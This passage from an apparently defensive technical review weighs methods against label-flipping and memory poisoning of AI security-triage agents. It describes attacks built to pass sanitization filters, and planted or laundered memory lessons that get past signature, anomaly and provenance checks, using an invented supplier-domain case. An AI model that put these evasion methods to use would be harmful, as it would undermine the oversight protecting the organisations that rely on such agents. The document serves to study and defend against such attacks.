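*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a neural network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones with enough training. But it usually learns the right ones first, because they follow consistent patterns. Wrong labels therefore tend to have a higher loss early in training, and many methods keep the low-loss labels and discard or replace the rest.

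*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that removes this difference. The attacker trains a network, records which wrong label would fit each image worst, and flips the labels of the images where the misfit is greatest. These images are typical of their class, so the false labels form clusters that look like a separate pattern. When 40 percent of the labels in an image collection were flipped this way, a network learned the false labels before the true ones.

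The study compares how the same methods handle random errors, errors that depend on the image, and errors chosen by an attacker. Eleven leading methods did significantly worse on the chosen errors. Zhang and colleagues' defense nudges every label in the direction that raises its loss. The loss rises more for false labels, so they can be told apart again. The defense did better than existing methods against their attack, and on ordinary noise it did about as well as the method it extends. But the attack they tested uses a large share of false labels to lower overall accuracy, unlike an attack that uses a few dozen false labels about one campaign.

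Most of these methods also ignore who entered each label. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) proposes combining them with a separate step that learns from several labelers, and sets up tests with some hostile labelers. Like other annotator models, this step could still miss an insider who lies about only one domain.

### Relabeling by nearest neighbors

A simpler way to repair labels is to compare each example with the ones most like it. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a method that finds the nearest neighbors of every training example and gives it their most common label if a large enough share of them agree. Label sanitization assumes that a flipped label will stand out because the examples around it still have correct labels.

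The tests of label sanitization used three datasets: breast cancer measurements, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam, with 100 training examples per run. The simulated attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and repeatedly flipped whichever label would do the most damage. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, the error rate of an undefended classifier rose by factors of 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5, respectively. Sanitization brought the error rate close to normal on the cancer and spam data and slightly above normal on the digits. When there was no attack, sanitization made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

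The attacker in this test didn't try to evade the defense. Paudice and colleagues left evasive attackers and coordinated false labels to future research.

Suppose the SOC in the invented case relabels an email if at least six of its ten nearest neighbors have a different label. If honest mistakes occur at random on 2 percent of emails, the chance that six or more of the ten neighbors are mislabeled is about 1 in 80 million. Random errors would therefore almost never cause the SOC to change a correct label.

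In the poisoned campaign, 80 percent of the labels are false. If the ten neighbors are all from the campaign and each has an 80 percent chance of a false label, the probability that at least six are false is

the sum, for *k* from 6 to 10, of C(10, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(10 − *k*) = about 97 percent

The exact figure is slightly higher because the group has only 50 members. False labels therefore win nearly every local vote, and the method changes nearly all of the 10 honest labels to false ones. The number of wrong labels in the campaign rises from 40 to about 49.

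The same method would have worked if the attacker had controlled only 15 of the 50 labels. The correct label would then win about 85 percent of the votes and the wrong label about 5 percent, so the number of wrong labels would fall from 15 to about 4. The method's success depends on whether the attacker controls a majority of the labels on similar emails, which can take very few labels in a small campaign.

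Bal and colleagues found that sanitization can considerably reduce accuracy. On their artificial data points, it lowered accuracy from 96.8 to 88.1 percent when all the labels were correct. In a set of 50,000 film reviews, they flipped the labels that most influenced a language model trained on the reviews. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the same type of classifier was 70.6 percent accurate with sanitization and 85.7 percent accurate without it. At that level of poisoning, many neighborhoods may have had mostly false labels.

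### When filters delete the attacks and keep the poison

Instead of changing suspicious labels, a filter removes the examples that carry them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters. They remove examples that

- are far from the center of their class
- are far from the center along the line between the two classes
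- have a high loss
- don't fit the main directions of variation in the data
- are far from their five nearest neighbors

The existing attacks tested in the paper all failed against these filters, so filtering does stop an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. The paper then introduces three attacks designed to get past all five filters. By adding only 3 percent poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 percent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 percent.

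Koh and colleagues designed attacks that place the poisoned examples close together, so none looks isolated. The attacks also calculate examples that stay within the limits the other filters enforce. The researchers conclude that anomaly filters suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the false examples.

These results assume a powerful attacker who sees the clean training data and the test data, knows how the defender trains the classifier, and adds complete examples instead of just changing labels. The attacker's aim was to raise the overall error of linear classifiers. An outside criminal would rarely know this much, though an insider might know much of it.

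Filters and neighbor votes also have a downside when nobody is attacking the training data. Suppose a new kind of intrusion produces three alerts, and analysts correctly label all three malicious. Each alert has at most two others like it among its ten nearest neighbors. If the other eight are harmless, the vote changes all three labels to "harmless". A group needs at least six such alerts for its members to tie the vote and keep their labels.

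A filter based on the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor may delete the same three alerts, because each has only two close neighbors, and could keep the 40 poisoned emails from the invented case, which have many close neighbors. Koh and colleagues suggest a defender might discard the most unusual 5 percent of each class. A SOC with 200 malicious examples would then lose 10, which may be the most valuable because they least resemble known attacks.

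At NCSA, one server produced nearly all the alerts from successful attacks. A neighbor vote would probably keep the hundreds of alerts about that server, which are largely redundant, but might lose the few others. Any SOC that cleans its labels automatically should exempt confirmed attacks.

### Certificates against a limited number of flips

Randomized smoothing makes a definite promise about each prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, imagine flipping every training label with a small probability *q*, training a classifier on the result and asking it about one new example. If one repeated this many times, the classifiers would vote on the answer. When the vote is lopsided, changing a few of the original labels can't reverse it. If the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes, the prediction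 is safe against up to

*r* = ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ [2(1 − 2*q*) × ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*))]

changed labels, rounded down. With *q* at 10 percent, a 99 percent majority gives 0.9, which protects against no flips at all. A majority of 99.99 percent gives 2.2, so the prediction is safe against two. A more laborious calculation roughly doubles the number.

Training thousands of classifiers for each prediction would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a bound on the vote mathematically and establish majorities extremely close to 100 percent.

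One test used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. An attacker flipping at most 23 labels could change an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99 percent of test images. The smoothed classifier's prediction was correct and guaranteed against 23 flips on 81.3 percent. On a harder task with 50,000 images in ten classes, half of the test images had a correct prediction guaranteed against 175 flips, or 0.35 percent of the labels. Smoothing reduced accuracy somewhat, for example from 99.1 percent to 94.5 percent when telling ones from sevens.

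This kind of guarantee suits targeted poisoning because it applies to individual predictions and holds whichever labels the attacker changes, up to a certain number. In the invented case, the attacker changed 40 labels, so a guarantee against 23 flips would not protect a prediction. A single bulk closure of 200 alerts would exceed even the guarantee against 175.

The features must also come from a source that the attacker hasn't poisoned. Rosenfeld and colleagues took their features from other images or learned them without labels. If a SOC first trains a language model on its own dispositions and then smooths only the last step, the guarantee doesn't cover what the language model learned. A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier has already learned the wrong answer from honest mistakes, the certificate applies to that answer.

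### Training against a simulated attacker

FLORAL, the method that Bal and colleagues propose, prepares a classifier for false labels by adding some during training. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends mainly on a limited number of influential examples. In each round:

1. A simulated attacker lists the examples with the most influence on the boundary.
2. The attacker picks some of them at random and flips their labels.
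3. The classifier takes one training step on the altered labels.

Over many rounds, the boundary comes to depend less on any one label. The method assumes that a real attacker would also target influential examples and could flip only a limited number of labels.

On the film reviews, the language model RoBERTa fell from 91 to 78 percent accuracy when 40 percent of the labels were false, while FLORAL scored 86.4 percent. Most of FLORAL's resistance seems to have come from the choice of classifier, because an ordinary support vector machine using features from RoBERTa scored 85.7 percent. With 10 percent false labels, FLORAL and the ordinary support vector machine both scored 90.4 percent. FLORAL helped more on the artificial points, where a quarter of the labels were false and its best score was 80.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for the ordinary support vector machine.

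Bal and colleagues also found that FLORAL neutralized 25 to 35 percent of the labels that were already poisoned when training began. They acknowledge that results may differ under other attacks. Their main measure is accuracy on the whole test set, but a SOC would need to know how FLORAL performs on the one group of emails the attacker cares about.

### Test a method on chosen flips as well as random ones

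A team that wants to use one of these methods can find out how it handles both kinds of error on the team's own data:

1. Take a set of past alerts with verified labels. Include a group of similar malicious alerts and a few rare attacks, and hold some of each back for testing.
2. Train the system three times: on the correct labels, with 40 labels flipped at random, and with 40 flipped inside the chosen group.
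3. Measure accuracy on the held-back alerts from that group separately from overall accuracy.
4. Count how many false labels the method repaired, how many correct labels it changed and how many rare attacks it removed.
5. Repeat the third training run with flips chosen by a colleague who knows how the defense works.

Step 3 matters because overall accuracy barely changes when a system misjudges one small group.

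### Attacks these methods weaken and attacks they leave intact

| Attack | Likely effect of noise-robust training |
|---|---|
| Many false labels scattered over unrelated alerts | Much weaker, because correct labels outnumber false ones nearly everywhere |
| False labels on a minority of similar alerts | Weaker, especially with neighbor relabeling |
| A few false labels against a certified classifier | No effect on predictions whose guarantee covers that number |
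| False labels on most alerts in a small group | Mostly intact, and relabeling can make them worse |
| A phrase or other mark that the attacker adds to emails | Probably intact if most training emails with that mark have false labels |
| Induced error that fools every analyst | Intact |
| One false lesson in an agent's memory | Intact, because there are no other labels to outweigh it |

Induced error is especially hard for these methods because it can leave no disagreement to detect. If the forged announcement from purchasing convinces every analyst, they will label all 50 emails in a campaign harmless. Neighboring examples will then have matching labels, the loss will be low, and a certificate would show only that the prediction is stable.

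Noise-robust training also has no effect on feedback that changes verdicts without retraining. If a verdict relies on a false investigation rate or a false lesson, cleaning the training labels later won't undo it.

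## Whether review, voting and memory checks stop poisoning

To stop a false lesson before it changes verdicts, a SOC has to check the lesson or the people who submit and approve it. One accepted lesson can affect hundreds of alerts, so even a slow check may be worth the time. The obvious check is to ask more than one analyst. This works well against honest mistakes and fairly well against one dishonest account, but it can fail completely when an attacker has arranged the evidence.

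### Three reviewers and one forged announcement

In this invented case, three analysts independently review every lesson that would make the agent treat some emails as harmless. Each wrongly approves a bad lesson 10 percent of the time. A majority approves it if at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent

If an attacker controls one of the three accounts, that account always approves, so the attacker needs only one of the two honest reviewers to approve by mistake. If each honest reviewer independently does so 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

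Now suppose all three are honest, but each searches the company's mail and finds the forged announcement from the purchasing department. If it convinces each of them 80 percent of the time, the results are as follows:

| Rule for approving a lesson | Honest reviewers, genuine evidence | Attacker controls one reviewer | Honest reviewers, forged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 100% | 80% |
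| Majority of three | 2.8% | 19% | 90% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 1% | 51% |

Majority voting reduces errors when each reviewer is usually right and increases them when each is usually wrong, so the forged announcement is more effective against three reviewers than against one. The last column assumes that the reviewers differ in how easily they believe the announcement. If they all reason alike, they will all approve or all refuse, so voting makes no difference and every rule in the table gives 80 percent.

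Requiring all three reviewers to agree is safer, but it also blocks more sound lessons. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound lessons, the rule will block 27 percent of them.

Reviewers need independent evidence as well as separate accounts. Separate accounts make it harder for an insider or someone with a stolen login to approve their own feedback, but they don't help when every reviewer relies on the same forged evidence. To catch a forgery, at least one reviewer has to check a source the attacker couldn't have controlled, for example by calling the supplier on the number in the signed contract.

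That reviewer also needs a veto. Suppose the caller is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but the other two rely on the forged announcement. The false lesson still passes a majority vote 66 percent of the time, because the other two usually outvote the caller. If the caller has a veto, the lesson passes at most 5 percent of the time. Giving more weight to analysts with a good record does not replace the veto, because an attacker can earn a good record on easy cases, as one could have done on PhishTank.

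Microsoft's agent has no approval step, so a team would have to review lessons before analysts save them, and nothing in the documented procedure would enforce this. The work is manageable if the team reviews only lessons that lead the agent to close alerts.

Giving one of the three votes to an AI could make the majority less reliable. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts together with up to 25 of the underlying events and details about the users and devices involved. It closed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but also between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which those events included part of an attack. If an AI that misses half of all attacks replaces one of the three analysts, the majority's error rate rises from 2.8 to 10 percent, the same as for one analyst working alone.

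A better use of AI is to make it search more before it closes an alert. Tsegai and colleagues built the triage design AIDA to correct the weaknesses of five others. It has to meet a higher standard to dismiss an alert than to escalate one, and it averaged 2.78 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.93 before an escalation. A SOC could likewise require outside confirmation only for lessons that classify activity as harmless.

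More searching and a second opinion are still limited when both rely on the same logs. AIDA's final stage changed the provisional verdict in 31 of 1,247 investigations. All 31 changes were correct, but each turned an escalation into a dismissal, so the final stage caught none of the seven attacks that AIDA missed. Three of those seven were the alerts whose log line was otherwise identical to a harmless one, so rereading the log can't distinguish them.

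### Contributor limits, model comparison and gold sets

After describing the Gmail attacks, Bursztein recommends three measures against skewed feedback. They suit a service that learns from millions of votes, but each is much weaker when the attacker needs the system to learn only one lesson.

**Limiting each contributor's share** keeps a few users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. The service can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further example from the same user less weight. Suppose 10,000 honest users cast three votes each, and an attacker with 50 stolen accounts casts 400 votes from each. The attacker has 20,000 of the 50,000 votes, or 40 percent. With a cap of five votes per account, that share falls to 0.8 percent. The attacker can respond by using more accounts, which is realistic in webmail but difficult in a SOC with nine analysts.

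Marsh's account submitted one correction, so no reasonable cap would have blocked it. A cap can also discard good feedback. If the server specialist handles 60 percent of server alerts, limiting everyone to an equal share discards labels from the person who knows the servers best. Limiting the effect of each lesson makes more sense than limiting the number of lessons. For example, a new lesson might expire after closing 20 alerts unless a second person renews it.

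Bursztein suggests comparing the new classifier with the old one before launch, either through a dark launch, in which the new classifier runs on live traffic without acting on its verdicts, or through a test on past data. A large poisoning campaign that shifts the boundary between spam and legitimate mail should change many verdicts at once, which gives the team a reason to stop the launch.

One targeted lesson changes very few verdicts on past mail. Before Marsh's correction, the company had received only harmless newsletters and one invoice email from northgate-billing.example. If the agent already considered the newsletters harmless, a comparison on past mail would show a single changed verdict, the one Marsh meant to change. A legitimate correction would look the same. The comparison would also miss the emails that the attacker plans to send next.

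Bursztein recommends a **gold set**, a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new model must classify accurately before launch. A poisoning campaign that makes the filter worse in general will cause failures on this set. But if the poisoning affects only 1 in 5,000 emails, a gold set of 200 emails drawn at random has about a 4 percent chance of including an affected one. If the affected emails all come from a domain the attacker registered last week, the chance is zero, because nobody has had time to add one to the set.

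A team can improve on this by writing a few test emails for each new lesson. For Marsh's lesson, one might come from the same domain and ask finance to send payments to a different bank account, and another might link to a fake sign-in page. If the agent closes these as harmless because of the lesson, the lesson is too broad. This test is useful even when nobody knows whether the domain is genuine, since criminals also break into real suppliers' mailboxes. It won't catch a fake invoice that looks ordinary, because the lesson is supposed to let ordinary-looking invoices through.

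### When the false lesson comes first

The conflict check in Microsoft's phishing agent deals with single lessons, but it fills only part of this gap. It can catch two analysts who contradict each other, and could also stop an attacker who tries to reverse a correct lesson already in memory. An attacker can avoid the check by choosing a domain that nobody has given feedback on, because there is no earlier lesson to contradict.

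If a false lesson is stored first, the check could flag a later honest correction as the conflict. This is an inference from the documented procedure, since there seems to be no published test of the check. The analyst can then rewrite the correction or, according to Microsoft, save it without teaching the agent. Both are easier than finding a Security Administrator to reject the old lesson, but both leave the false lesson in use. Following Microsoft's advice to keep new feedback consistent with earlier feedback would also tend to leave it in use.

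*MemForm* provides some experimental support for the idea that order matters. Its agents sometimes behaved differently after storing the same authentic experiences in a different order. The effect depended on how the agent updated its memory, so the result doesn't show how Microsoft's agent behaves. A team can find out by submitting a false lesson about a test domain, followed by the correct one, in an environment that doesn't handle real email.

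The conflict message is still useful because it leads the second analyst to the first lesson, which might otherwise never be reread. For each conflict, the team should have someone who wrote neither lesson check both against an outside source, without favoring the older one.

### Why perfect recall can be misleading

REFINE, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, revises one set of written instructions instead of storing separate lessons. Its main protection is a strict requirement on recall, the share of threats that the agent escalates. It works as follows:

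1. A language model reads 100 past alerts of one type, with the analysts' dispositions, and writes initial instructions.
2. The agent applies the instructions to a batch of five alerts. The selection favors alerts that earlier instructions got wrong, starting with missed threats.
3. The model reviews the agent's reasoning and revises the instructions, for up to three rounds per batch.
4. A revision that catches every threat in the batch goes on to a test on all 100 alerts.
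5. After many batches, REFINE chooses the most accurate instructions among those with perfect recall on the 100 alerts. If none qualify, people triage all alerts of that type.

Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four types of alert from a large company's SOC, using DeepSeek-V3.2. It reached perfect recall on all four sets of 100 alerts. They then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type and compared them with the same model without learned instructions:

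| Alert type | Threats among 150 later alerts | Recall without REFINE | Recall with REFINE | Accuracy without REFINE | Accuracy with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 97.7% | 100% | 49.0% | 63.0% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | 77.3% | 80.7% | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| Theft of password hashes | 19 | 82.7% | 100% | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | 88.7% | 98.3% |

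These are good results for honest labels. Two competing methods, which could accept more missed threats in exchange for higher accuracy, caught only 49 and 58 percent of the threats among the suspicious programs. But even with honest labels, REFINE missed about a fifth of later threats after catching all the earlier ones. The perfect score in the last row is based on only five threats, and an agent that catches 55 percent of such threats would catch all five about one time in twenty.

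The labels are the analysts' daily dispositions, and nobody checked them against an independent answer. When analysts label similar alerts differently, Chen and colleagues attribute this to different standards or context, not error. That is often sensible, because one scanner may be authorized and another not. In their prompt for revising instructions, they tell the model to look for the detail that explains the difference and add it as a condition.

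If an attacker caused the difference, however, the detail that explains it may be the attacker's own domain or program. REFINE could then turn a false label into a precise exception for the attacker. The prompt does include instructions not to make up lists of trusted domains in advance, and to require evidence that rules out the risk before a dismissal. These might block the crudest exceptions. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, since they assume nobody manipulates the labels.

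Under poisoning, the recall requirement doesn't cover the mislabeled threats, and dismissing them raises measured accuracy. Suppose again that an attacker has gotten two of the eight escalated alerts about password hashes closed. Two candidate sets of instructions each escalate the remaining six and agree with the analysts on 90 of the 98 correctly labeled alerts, but only the second escalates the two mislabeled threats. Both have a measured recall of 6 out of 6. Measured accuracy is 92 percent for the first and 90 percent for the second, whose two correct escalations count as mistakes under the false labels. REFINE would choose the first, whose true recall is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent.

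An attacker could also label a harmless alert "escalate". To pass, instructions would then have to escalate that alert, and perhaps many others like it. In the worst case, no instructions pass and people have to triage every alert, which takes a lot of work but doesn't hide an attack.

After deployment, analysts check a sample of the alerts that the agent closed, and any missed threat they find triggers a new round of learning. These checks could reveal a poisoned exception, but slowly. If the agent closes 1,000 alerts a week, two of them come from the attacker's activity and analysts recheck 5 percent, they have about a 10 percent chance of seeing either one that week. They also have to recognize it as a threat, which they may not do if they rely on the same forged evidence. The new round learns from recent dispositions, so the team has to correct the false ones before it starts.

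### Defenses for an agent's memory

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that examines the memories themselves, comparing related ones instead of judging each alone. Given a request, the agent retrieves several memories, usually four in the paper's tests, and reasons from each one separately. It then drops any memory that leads to reasoning too different from the rest. It also records the rejected reasoning and revises any later plan that resembles it.

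Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by more than 95 percent, but the reduction varied by attack stage and task. In tests on a health-records agent, the agent retrieved the planted memories every time without the defense and at most 2.1 percent of the time with it. The attack still achieved its final goal 36 percent of the time in two of the four configurations, down from 100 percent, and 6 and 13 percent of the time in the other two. On general-knowledge questions, the rate at which it achieved that goal fell by only 5 to 19 percentage points. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini and small Llama models, which are now old.

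The defense also lowered accuracy on harmless health-record tasks from 83.0 to 71.3 percent in the worst configuration, but raised it in some others.

The method depends on most memories being sound and on having enough of them to compare. In one test, the attack succeeded 42 percent of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4 percent of the time when it retrieved eight. A SOC that has just heard of a new supplier may have only one lesson about it, with nothing to compare it to. And if an attacker has planted three of the four relevant lessons, the honest one will look like the outlier.

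Planted lessons may also be detectable from what they have in common. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks who wrote the retrieved memories, whether they arrived in a burst and whether they share a context, and a language model judges the borderline cases. Across 12 attacks, the median detection rate was 100 percent with this combined method, compared with 30 percent when a model judged each entry alone. The method would suit a case where a stolen account submits ten corrections in an hour. However, a single planted lesson has no burst or related entries to detect, and an honest analyst working through a backlog may produce both a burst and a shared author.

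Other defenses check memories before the agent stores them. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a system that accepts each proposed memory, sends it for review, or quarantines it. *MEMSAD* (2026) presents an anomaly check that takes about two milliseconds per entry and could run alongside A-MemGuard. Nobody has compared the two directly because A-MemGuard's code was not yet available. Catching a bad lesson before it is stored keeps it from affecting later verdicts. But an anomaly check can only catch a lesson that looks abnormal, and "Invoice notices from northgate-billing.example are not malicious" looks like any other lesson about a supplier.

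*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) shows that false notes can pass memory checks. In its experiments, an attacker with permission to write to memory plants notes claiming that the agent has already carried out a safety step, so that the agent skips it. Against GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, reworded notes succeeded 99 percent of the time when the defense checked for a valid signature, and 85 percent when it looked for unusual entries. The signature check failed because the attacker had taken over an authorized writer. Marsh's lesson would likewise carry Marsh's valid signature in all four versions of the story.

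The paper's own defense relies on a separate log instead of the note's wording. The log records each safety step the agent has carried out, and only the agent's trusted code can write to it. The agent may skip a step only if the log confirms the note's claim. All 300 reworded attacks on each of three models failed, and the defense never blocked a legitimate skip. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the defense protects only decisions that someone has connected to the log. Old log entries also keep authorizing skips unless the team sets an expiry date.

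A SOC could apply this to lessons by checking facts against records that neither the analyst nor the attacker can change. If a lesson names a supplier's domain, the agent could look for that domain in the finance department's register of approved suppliers. But if anyone with access to the purchasing mailbox can add a supplier by sending a form, the attacker can forge that record too. For many lessons, such as one about the usual style of a newsletter, no such record exists.

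Another approach limits what a memory can authorize based on its source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compares five kinds of defense on eight models. Some attacks "laundered" the planted text, for example by having the agent summarize or repeat it, so it seemed to come from a more trusted source. Laundering succeeded 68 percent of the time against a defense that scored how trustworthy the content seemed, and 47 percent against one that tracked where memories came from. The paper's own method, which ties a memory's authority to its original source, reduced the success rate to zero without blocking legitimate actions.

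Induced error can make an attacker's text harder to trace because a person repeats it as their own. Once Marsh had retyped the attacker's claim as a comment, it seemed to come from a trusted analyst. To keep its real origin traceable, Marsh would have to attach the announcement as a source, and someone would have to check the purchasing mailbox. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which checks memories when agents store, retrieve, promote or share them, also depends on reliable information about origin and can miss entries that stay below its thresholds.

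Memory defenses can still be useful, but these weaknesses are a reason not to rely on any single one. The defenses tested in *MemForm* also gave only partial protection, and the amount varied with the stage of memory formation the attacker manipulated.

### What false alarms cost

Nearly all lessons are given in good faith, so most of those a memory defense examines are harmless. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of four defenses when nobody was attacking. The test ran each defense three times on five long conversations and 255 questions about them.

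A filter for suspicious phrases never blocked anything. A check on who had written each message also blocked nothing, because the data attributed every message to the user. A language model that screened messages before storage blocked 0.4 percent of them. The defense that lost the most memories used a language model to judge each memory when the agent retrieved it. It dropped only 2.2 percent of the memories it judged, but it dropped at least one memory for 14.9 percent of questions. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, the auditor found good reason to drop only two.

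None of the defenses detectably reduced answer accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Together, the four defenses increased the amount of text the models processed by 4.5 percent. The direct downside may therefore be small, but the test used everyday conversations. The harm to a SOC could be greater if a defense dropped the agent's only lesson about an authorized scanner, because the agent might then escalate that scanner's alerts every night.

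False alarms also make each warning less informative. Suppose 1 lesson in 1,000 is planted, and a defense flags 95 percent of planted lessons and 2.2 percent of honest ones. It would flag about 22 honest lessons and probably the planted one, so a flagged lesson would have only about a 4 percent chance of being planted. That justifies calling the supplier, but not suspecting the analyst. Wording filters can be far more disruptive. The one Rahman and Kim tested blocked a third of legitimate skips in their main experiment and half in another, yet it let reworded attacks through.

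### Controls and the causes they address

No published study appears to have tested these controls on poisoned analyst feedback, so the ratings below are judgments based on how each control works and on tests in other settings.

| Control | Honest error | Malicious insider | Stolen account | Induced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on shared evidence | Strong if mistakes are independent | Useful if the insider has one vote | Useful if the thief has one account | None, or makes it worse |
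| Outside confirmation with a veto | Strong | Strong if someone else confirms | Strong if the thief can't pose as the person confirming | Strong if the attacker can't alter the outside source |
| Limit on each contributor | Slight | Stops bulk labels, not one lesson | Stops bulk labels unless the thief has many accounts | Slight |
| Comparison of old and new models | Finds broad changes | Misses one narrow lesson | Misses one narrow lesson | Misses one narrow lesson |
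| Gold set that must pass | Finds errors on the cases it covers | Weak for a new domain | Weak for a new domain | Weak for a new domain |
| Test emails for each lesson | Finds lessons that are too broad | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Conflict check | Finds some contradictions | Weak if the false lesson comes first | Weak if the false lesson comes first | Weak, and may obstruct the later correction |
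| Perfect recall on analysts' labels | Protects correctly labeled threats | None for threats the insider mislabels | None for threats the thief mislabels | None for threats that deceived the analyst |
| Consensus among memories | Useful if most related lessons are right | Weak for a new domain | Weak for a new domain | Weak for a new domain |
| Author and timing checks | Slight, with some false alarms | Finds bursts, not one lesson | Finds bursts, not one lesson | None for one lesson |
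| Signature on each lesson | None | None | None if the thief can sign as the analyst | None |
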